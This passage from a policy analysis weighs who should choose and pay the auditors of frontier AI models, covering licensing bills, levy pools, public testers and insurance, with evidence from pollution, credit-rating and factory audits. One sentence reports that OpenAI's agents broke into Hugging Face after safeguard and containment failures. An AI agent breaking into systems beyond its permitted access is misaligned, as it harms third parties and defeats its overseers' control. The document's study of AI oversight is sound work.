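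In Connecticut, applicants for IVO approval propose their own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and target levels for meeting it. The commissioner can reject a lax proposal and later suspend or revoke an approval if the IVO's process proves ineffective or misleading. Still, Connecticut leaves even more of the standard-setting to the verifier than the federal bill does. If two approved IVOs set different targets for the same danger, a developer can choose the IVO with the less demanding target.

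California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered a larger reward. It would have shielded developers from tort liability (liability for harm to others) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed this session, though AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. A larger reward makes developers willing to pay more for a verifier likely to grant it. The shield is also worth most to companies that expect many lawsuits, whose models may be the ones that most need strict examination.

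The European Union does not license AI auditors. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception prevents a shortage of auditors from halting a release, which is a real concern because there are so few. But the developer first judges who is qualified, and a developer that searches half-heartedly may find no one.

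| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the developer gains by passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The developer, from federally licensed IVOs. The largest developers must hire one. | The developer, which must retain the IVO | No legal protection, but no adverse report in the government's hands |
| Connecticut (pilot from July 2027) | The developer, from up to five state-approved IVOs, if it joins | Probably the developer; OLR's analysis names no payer | Evidence it can use in some private lawsuits |
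| SB 813, California (failed) | The developer, from accredited private organisations, if it joins | Typically the developer, according to AI Frontiers | A shield from tort liability |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with no licensed list | In practice, the developer | Part of its case that it complies with the AI Act |

### Competing on leniency

The main objection to all four schemes is that they let the developer choose its auditor. AI Frontiers argues that verifiers selected and paid by developers have a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the federal bill a meaningful step forward but says it still lacks truly independent verification.

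Competition could make this worse. Suppose two licensed IVOs each charge $3 million a year, but one would insist on a $25 million repair to a model that the other would accept as it is. Even if the strict IVO worked for free, hiring it would cost the developer more. When a finding costs so much more than the fee, a strict verifier can't win the client back by being cheaper or faster. The developer can find the lenient IVO without asking anyone for a favour, just by hearing which one gave its competitors less trouble.

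Being strict would benefit an auditor if someone important to the developer valued strictness. For instance, a bank might buy only from developers that a particular IVO had verified. Fathom hopes its trusted signal will work this way. This incentive works best for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as a model leaking their data.

The threat of losing its licence also restrains an IVO, but only if somebody is likely to notice its leniency. Suppose a careful IVO would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, and a lenient one lets it rise to one in 200. Even with five times the risk, there is a 97.5% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe, so an official who waits for a disaster before questioning an IVO's work will probably not discover that it was lenient.

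### Auditing the auditors

The usual answer is to inspect the auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors select some of a firm's past audits and check whether the evidence on file supports the firm's opinion. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues for similar oversight of AI auditors. He thinks people will always doubt the impartiality of a business whose clients pay to be assessed, so accreditors should oversee the auditors to make sure they follow the rules.

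An AI inspector could take a stored copy of a model, rerun the IVO's tests, and ask why the IVO had dismissed an alarming result. A lenient IVO would then risk being caught even in a year without accidents. The House of Representatives bill already contains much of what an inspector would need. IVOs and developers must keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, which resembles the buyer's own check in a company sale. But the bill doesn't schedule routine inspections, so an overstretched office might use these powers only after something had gone wrong.

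Inspection has two weaknesses. Inspectors need the same scarce skills as the people they inspect, and they can only hold an IVO to the existing standard. If an IVO accepted a dangerous model because it expected large benefits, an inspector might disagree but be unable to show that the IVO broke a rule.

Requiring conflict disclosure is cheaper. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make IVOs report their sources of funding and revenue, and the lead assessor must certify in each report that the IVO has no conflict of interest as the regulations define it. These rules would reveal, for example, that an IVO earned $3 million from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it. Fathom writes that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate. But disclosure would not reduce the conflict created by the audit fee itself, because everyone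 already knows that the developer pays it.

The bill's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry raises the same problem. An IVO that audits only AI developers will get most of its income from that industry, so the requirement, read literally, would disqualify nearly every specialist. The regulations will have to set a limit on how dependent an IVO can be. They might, for example, cap the share of its revenue that comes from one client. But perhaps only half a dozen developers are large enough to need an IVO, so a low cap could leave few organisations able to comply.

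The bill is more specific about another audit, which doesn't require a licensed auditor. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months must hire a third party every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The provisions on IVOs contain no equivalent rule about fees, although the Under Secretary could add one.

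Standard terms of engagement would go further by taking some matters out of the negotiation between developer and auditor. The bill does this for access and for delivery of the report, so an IVO can't win a client by agreeing to look at less or to report to the developer first. Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A small evaluator that refuses bad terms alone may lose the contract, but it is in a stronger position if its competitors have promised to refuse them too. However, the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator that ignores it becomes more attractive to a developer that wants an easy assessment. The Under Secretary could make similar conditions binding by writing them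 into the minimum requirements for IVO assessments.

Neither the bill nor a minimum standard for running evaluations governs what happens when the contract ends. The bill sets no minimum term for engaging an IVO and doesn't require developers to rotate between IVOs or explain a dismissal. Regulations could fix a term of, say, four years and make a developer justify ending it early. But the developer could still switch to another licensed IVO in the fifth year without giving a reason, and an IVO that wanted to keep the client would know this while writing the fourth year's reports.

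## The case for having someone else choose and pay the auditor

Some critics think refining the licence will not solve this problem, because an IVO would still want to be rehired and licensing only shortens the list of auditors the developer can shop among. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument in the AI Frontiers essay on referees. He accepts that an IVO would fear for its reputation and its licence, but expects the desire for repeat business to be stronger, as he thinks it was for credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

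Weil also doubts that inspecting the IVOs would help much. The government would need officials who could second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and if it could reliably find such people, it would have little reason to hand verification to private firms. Supporters can again reply that judging a method is easier than inventing one. But the market would still reward the leniency that inspectors were trying to catch, and Weil would rather remove that incentive.

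Brundage and colleagues also warn, in an appendix to their paper, that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up rubber-stamping them, sometimes through unconscious bias. The appendix lists other possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and an industry-wide levy. The paper gives insurers and regulators particular attention but does not recommend any of the options, because there is little evidence about how well they work. The case for each therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

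### A levy that pays into a pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested share is 0.05%, so a company that spent $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company.

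A levy on five such companies would raise about $50 million to $250 million a year. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, one of the larger organisations that test frontier models, reports annual funding of £66 million. A levy too small for a developer to notice could therefore pay for a lot of testing.

The fund would award an auditor's next contract, so a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by hiring somebody else. An auditor could insist on a $25 million repair without losing future work, as long as the people running the fund valued strictness.

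But they may not if the industry captures the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to provide the first money and convene the founding members. Whoever sets up the fund will probably influence who runs it and which assessors qualify. Koivula and Tlaie reasonably want assessors to have a track record in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But if only experience with unreleased models counted, the fund could hire only assessors whom a developer had already agreed to work with, so developers would shape the list of candidates without interfering in any audit.

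Under the plan, an independent nonprofit would administer the fund, with advice from civil society as well as industry, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Rivalry between developers might also help. Each would like a lenient assessor for itself but has no reason to want one for its competitors, so a single company would find it harder to influence a shared fund than an auditor it pays directly. But rivalry would not protect against what all the developers want, such as narrow audits that never delay a launch.

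The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would not set the eligibility rules, but the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected a harsh auditor could stay out. A compulsory levy would remove that option but would require a law. The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would probably be subject to some of it.

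### Testing by a public body

A government can also employ the testers itself, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute and the United States does at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund the work, and the developer has no say in who does it.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and the annual reports of listed companies, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They distinguish auditors appointed by a public body from those selected by the audited company. Both want the next contract, so an auditor appointed by a public body has to impress that body with the quality of its work, while one selected by the company has a reason to be lenient.

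Their method for allocating audits has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical when the risk is severe or poorly understood, when checking the company's claims is expensive, and when the auditor must see sensitive information. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that one appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
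3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For advanced AI, this means public bodies would be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could examine a developer's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

The case studies fit this logic. Public bodies do much of the auditing in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private parties do most of it for radio devices and company accounts. But Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, and they assume that an arrangement suited to its industry will generally be effective. Their comparison gives good reason to think that frontier AI resembles industries where governments test directly, but it does not show whether government testers find more faults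 than private ones.

Staffing is an obvious difficulty. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen examining a single threat. If five developers each needed a dozen testers for each of four threats at once, that would be 240 people. Brundage and colleagues say the British institute has over 100 technical staff, and CAISI has substantially fewer resources. Stein and colleagues scaled their rough estimate to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number needed now is probably higher.

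The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers to audit, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private profession that must first be built. Government and private auditors would both have to recruit from the small group of specialists whom developers also try to hire. The shortage of experts would therefore affect every auditing model, though government pay scales and hiring rules may make it worse.

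Public bodies may also need the developer's consent for access. The British and American institutes have had deeper access before release than most outsiders, but Brundage and colleagues find that outside access in practice still depends on the developer's discretion. An institute in that position has some of the hired auditor's reasons to be agreeable. It has no fee to lose, but the developer might not send it the next model if it publishes something embarrassing.

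A law could make access compulsory, as Stein and colleagues recommend. OpenAI has itself proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that under this proposal CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The value of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's budget. If CAISI had enough staff to evaluate only two models at a time, and three developers submitted models in the same month, the third could release its model without a completed evaluation and without breaking any rule.

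### Audits that customers pay for

When a company is for sale, the buyer can hire its own accountants. The closest equivalent in AI is a large customer, such as a bank or hospital group, that hires an assessor before relying on a model. Miles Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that investors worried about unknown risks and business customers might come to demand audits. But demanding an audit does not change who pays for it. If a bank asks only for a certificate, the developer can choose anyone willing to issue one, so the bank would have to appoint the assessor or name it in the contract.

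Customers may each wait for somebody else to pay. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and would spare each of ten hospitals $1 million in losses. The audit is worth $10 million to the group, but no hospital would buy it alone. They could split the bill at $300,000 each, but a hospital that expected the other nine to go ahead might refuse to pay and read the report later. A trade association could solve this by collecting the money from all its members.

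Weil makes a more fundamental objection, using the example of UL, the American product-testing company formerly known as Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, which looks like the conflict of interest he complains about, but he thinks it works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. Someone choosing a toaster doesn't want it to catch fire. With AI, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, whom customers have little reason to protect.

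Governments are a partial exception, because they are large customers with duties to the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. A health ministry might still test only whether a model gives sound medical answers, and ignore whether it could help a hacker.

### An insurer with its own money at risk

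Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. In return for a premium, an insurer would pay for harms the developer caused to others, up to a limit. To set the premium, the insurer would have its own specialists or an independent firm assess the developer. It would keep monitoring the developer during the policy and could require the developer to fix problems as a condition of continued cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge whether any model was safe.

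The developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but leniency would now cost the insurer money. Suppose a model has a flaw that creates a one-in-five chance each year of $200 million in claims, an average of $40 million a year, and that repairing it costs $25 million. An insurer that requires the repair can charge about $40 million less than one that understands the flaw but doesn't require the repair, so the developer saves money by choosing the stricter insurer, even after paying for the repair. An insurer that overlooks the flaw could undercut both, but would probably discover its mistake within a few years.

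UL also began this way. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894, when electricity was a dangerous new technology, because they lost money whenever a building burned down. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates vehicles, for similar reasons. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer gains from reducing risk in two ways. It can offer cheaper premiums to win customers, and once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents.

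The insurer has this incentive only for losses that the developer can be made to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. California's main law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks, but it doesn't focus on making them liable for harm, as *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes. If victims rarely win in court, a compulsory policy will rarely pay out, and the insurer will have little reason to send in a demanding assessor.

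#### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers are already wary of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mainly blames a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use, how the clients govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance had the same problem. It took about 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, cyber insurers never found a way to verify clients' security well enough to discipline them.

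Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks before there was a history of losses, including satellite launches and, after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactors. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, not the exact probability of a disaster, and it can charge more when the evidence is thin. That surcharge would give developers a reason to be more transparent. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, adds that the federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

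These precedents show that insurers can set prices, but not that the prices will be right. A satellite insurer can correct its rates after launches fail, but because AI catastrophes are rare, an underpriced policy would go unnoticed, as would a lenient IVO. Insurers would also need reliable assessments to set their prices, and they now lack them. A commentator in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* expects mandatory audits to let insurers write clearer policies. If that is right, governments may have to pay for testing or impose a levy before insurers can take over.

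#### Losses too large to insure

An insurer's losses are limited by the policy and by its own capital. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion, and the policy pays at most $5 billion. The average harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $5 million. The insurer would therefore lose money by paying $25 million a year for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the public would benefit by far more than that.

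Weil concedes this. For extreme risks, he writes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. There are several proposals for making somebody bear more of the largest losses:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of a catastrophe that any one of them caused. Weil takes this idea from the Price-Anderson Act, under which an accident at one American reactor leads to charges on all of them.
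- The government could insure developers itself. Trout (2024) would make the scheme compulsory for developers of the largest models and charge riskier developers more.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral while the developer pays them regular interest, and they lose money if a defined catastrophe occurs.
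- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, so that a developer would pay something for a disaster it only narrowly avoided.

The first three increase the money available, but only up to a limit. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the $100 billion yearly cap on payouts in the federal terrorism insurance programme, another of his models. Near-miss damages don't require a fund that large, but someone has to detect the near miss.

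Weil also replies that the same precautions often reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. He points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after failures of safeguards and containment that could also contribute to a much worse event. The argument is convincing for containment, security against theft, and monitoring of agents, but less convincing for biological weapons. A filter on questions about pathogens prevents few ordinary insurance claims, so an insurer would have little financial reason to pay for a thorough test of it.

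Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees that insurance can reduce harm. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced policies to win customers and helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Weil relies on competition to produce accurate prices, whereas Trout prefers a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude, so that developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer. He would also bar a developer from insuring itself through a wholly owned subsidiary.

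Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards and have developers review one another's incidents. Each developer would help to pay for its rivals' failures, so it would have good reason to insist on strict audits of them. But the developers together would control the organisation that appoints the auditor, so the risk of capture would be much the same as in a levy pool. They might also agree to ignore any danger so large that none of them could pay for it.

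Supporters of insurance have commercial interests too. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised AI insurer, although he says it did not fund his 2025 paper. The paper by Brundage and colleagues includes Trout, one of his colleagues and Weil among its many co-authors. Kahn reports that the company has also donated to Brundage's institute. These interests don't make their reasoning wrong, but the firms that would sell compulsory insurance have as much to gain from it as auditors have from compulsory audits.

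### What a new payer leaves with the developer

Changing who pays shifts only one of the five levers of control. The developer can keep the other four, as it does when charitable grants fund the assessor. The models in this section go further because the new payer usually also appoints the assessor, but none is a complete solution.

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What the developer can still decide, unless a law or contract prevents it |
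|---|---|---|
| A foundation | The developer, by agreeing to work with it | Scope, access, publication and what to do about a finding |
| A levy pool | The pool | Access, publication and what to do about a finding |
| Taxpayers | The government | Access, where testing is voluntary, and whether to release the model |
| Large customers | The customers, if the developer cooperates | Access, publication and what to do about a finding, though customers can leave |
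| An insurer | The insurer, which the developer chose | Publication, and any repair that isn't a condition of cover |

An assessor can also have strong reasons to please a developer that isn't paying for the assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators that describe themselves as independent have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company he is evaluating, at four times his salary. The evaluator worries that he would lose both the job and his next invitation to test a model if his report were unfavourable. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't check for pending job offers and can't stop developers from using future access as leverage.

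A levy pool or government agency could deal with the job offer by banning its assessors from working for a developer for, say, two years after an audit. The loss of future access is harder to prevent without a law that requires developers to admit whoever the pool or agency sends. That law would also have to define the audit's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and having someone else pay the auditor would not have widened it.

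## Does choosing and paying the auditor change its findings?

The proposals to have someone other than the developer pay for audits assume that auditors report differently when the companies they examine hire them. Economists have tested this assumption in older industries, where they can compare thousands of audits and sometimes check them against a second measurement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

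*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most direct test, a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had had to submit an environmental audit every year. The rules included several of the protections that supporters of licensed AI auditors want. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

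But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new arrangement, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

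- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

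Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The hired auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found 59% of plants over it. The hired auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking implausibly clean.

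| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, hired auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants where the researchers had placed them, so the assigned auditors were not simply more honest firms. That estimate uses only the auditors' reports. When Duflo and colleagues also accounted for the repeat measurements, the estimate for these firms was in the same direction but less certain.

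The plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), although a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. With the most extreme readings capped, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over. More candid reports changed plants' behavior where a bad report had serious consequences. If the same holds for AI, a candid audit will not make a developer fix much unless somebody can act on its findings.

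The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If a pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. If the researchers assigned auditors but the fee was too low to cover the measurements, auditors would have a reason to skip them. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The bonus began for all the treated plants at once, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that some auditors were still underreporting pollution after they no longer depended on the plant for their fee. A levy pool for AI that chose and paid assessors, but never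 checked their work or rewarded accuracy, would leave out half of the package that worked in Gujarat.

The direction of the Gujarat result probably carries over to AI better than its size does. Much of the cheating in Gujarat was crude, and an AI assessor that invented a test score would risk exposure as soon as somebody else ran the test on the released model. An assessor that wanted to please a developer could instead, for example, choose easy tests, give up early on a difficult attack, or describe a worrying result mildly, all of which are harder to catch. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same outlets and compared them with a legal limit. Rerunning an assessor's tests on a stored copy of a model is fairly easy too, but it would only show whether the assessor reported those tests honestly. To find out whether it should have run harder ones, a second group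 of specialists would have to do much of the audit again.

There are also far fewer AI developers than plants in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market can give auditors better incentives, because reputation counts for more, but they add that American experience shows this isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

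Credit ratings are closer to AI audits in one respect, because a rating is a judgement about an uncertain future that no instrument can measure. Rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

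*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average than S&P did. After S&P switched, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Better company finances can't explain the rise, because they would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

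The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. In those cases, the agency or the issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating.

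This is better evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment, because the agency stayed the same and no one began checking its work at the same time. It doesn't completely separate payment from choice, since an issuer that pays for a rating can also threaten to stop paying.

Higher ratings may still be more accurate. Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that a contract between an agency and an issuer should help non-public information reach the agency. Bonsall studied the same change in the early 1970s and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's ratings before 1974 were too low because it had too little information.

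The two findings are compatible, since an agency could learn more from a paying client and also give that client the benefit of the doubt. Better information alone doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only for certain bonds, although an agency may learn most from private information when a company's finances are weak. AI developers make an argument much like Bonsall's when they say that a cooperative company can show assessors what an outsider would never find. If both findings are right about bonds, letting the developer hire the assessor could make an AI audit more reliable but less candid.

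More recent comparisons don't settle which payer is better. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay, including S&P and Fitch. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. A policy based only on who pays would treat S&P and Fitch alike, but an issuer that wanted a generous rating would prefer Fitch. This is a reason to worry about who chooses the auditor, even if the fee does little harm.

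How much a client is worth to the rating agency also seems to matter. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An AI assessor with four developers as clients has a great deal at stake with each. Some evaluators take no fee from developers, so this evidence applies to them only as far as access or future jobs can influence them as a fee would.

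Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues argue in a later study, according to Penn State, that rating agencies paid by issuers act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain. That is plausible for bonds, because enough companies default for investors to check an agency's record. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check an assessor's record this way, so its reputation will depend more on how its reports read than on whether they were right.

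### Factory inspections by a single company

Western brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, pay and fire safety, and specialist companies inspect the factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, using records provided by one of the largest of these companies. It compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not distort the result.

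Inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

Brands in this study nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, and all the inspectors worked for the same company. A factory therefore couldn't have got its lower count by switching to a more lenient inspection company. The gap might have been larger if factories could also have chosen the company, as AI developers that commission audits usually can.

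The main weakness is that no one repeated the inspections, so a lower count could mean that a factory really had fewer violations in the years when it paid. Short and colleagues controlled for the year, the number of earlier audits and whether the visit was announced, and their interviews indicated that brands didn't use a factory's record to decide who paid. But brands didn't decide at random either, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment.

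The researchers mainly studied the inspectors themselves, and some of the effects they found were as large as the effect of the fee. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, which fits the accountants' worry about familiarity. Teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That is more than the 0.6 violations associated with who paid, so a brand that took over the bill but got a badly trained team could learn less about the factory. A government or levy pool could likewise learn less about an AI model if it replaced a developer's experienced assessor with an independent one who didn't know how to attack a model.

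The fee may influence findings more in AI audits than in factory audits. Short and colleagues counted only violations that inspectors interpret the same way everywhere, such as a locked fire exit. They left out matters that inspectors interpret differently from country to country, such as the right to organise, where an inspector who wanted to be lenient would have more room. Much of an AI audit consists of judgements of that kind, because assessors haven't agreed on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many failed attacks show that a safeguard works.

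### Inspecting auditors whom the client still pays

Publicly traded American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2003 the PCAOB, the federal audit overseer, has inspected those auditors' work. If inspection has made company audits better, it might also improve AI audits, even if developers still pay for them.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether inspecting audit firms makes investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces unexpectedly high or low profits, investors should react more strongly if they trust the figures. Inspections reached different audit firms at different times, so the researchers could compare the reactions before and after. They compared clients of the largest audit firms with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the first inspections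 didn't cover.

Share prices reacted almost 20% more strongly to earnings news after PCAOB inspections began. The reaction also grew among clients of smaller audit firms, whose first inspections were spread over three years. Gipper and colleagues measured investors' beliefs, which could in principle have been wrong, but the investors had their own money at stake. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors throughout this period.

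Some evidence also suggests that inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm responded by issuing more adverse opinions, including to companies whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors weren't just protecting themselves by criticising everyone. They also charged higher fees, which suggests that the improvement took extra work.

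DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits. Auditors have told researchers that many of the deficiencies inspectors report are differences of professional judgement, but the PCAOB disputes this. Inspectors of AI audits would face that complaint more often because their field has fewer settled methods.

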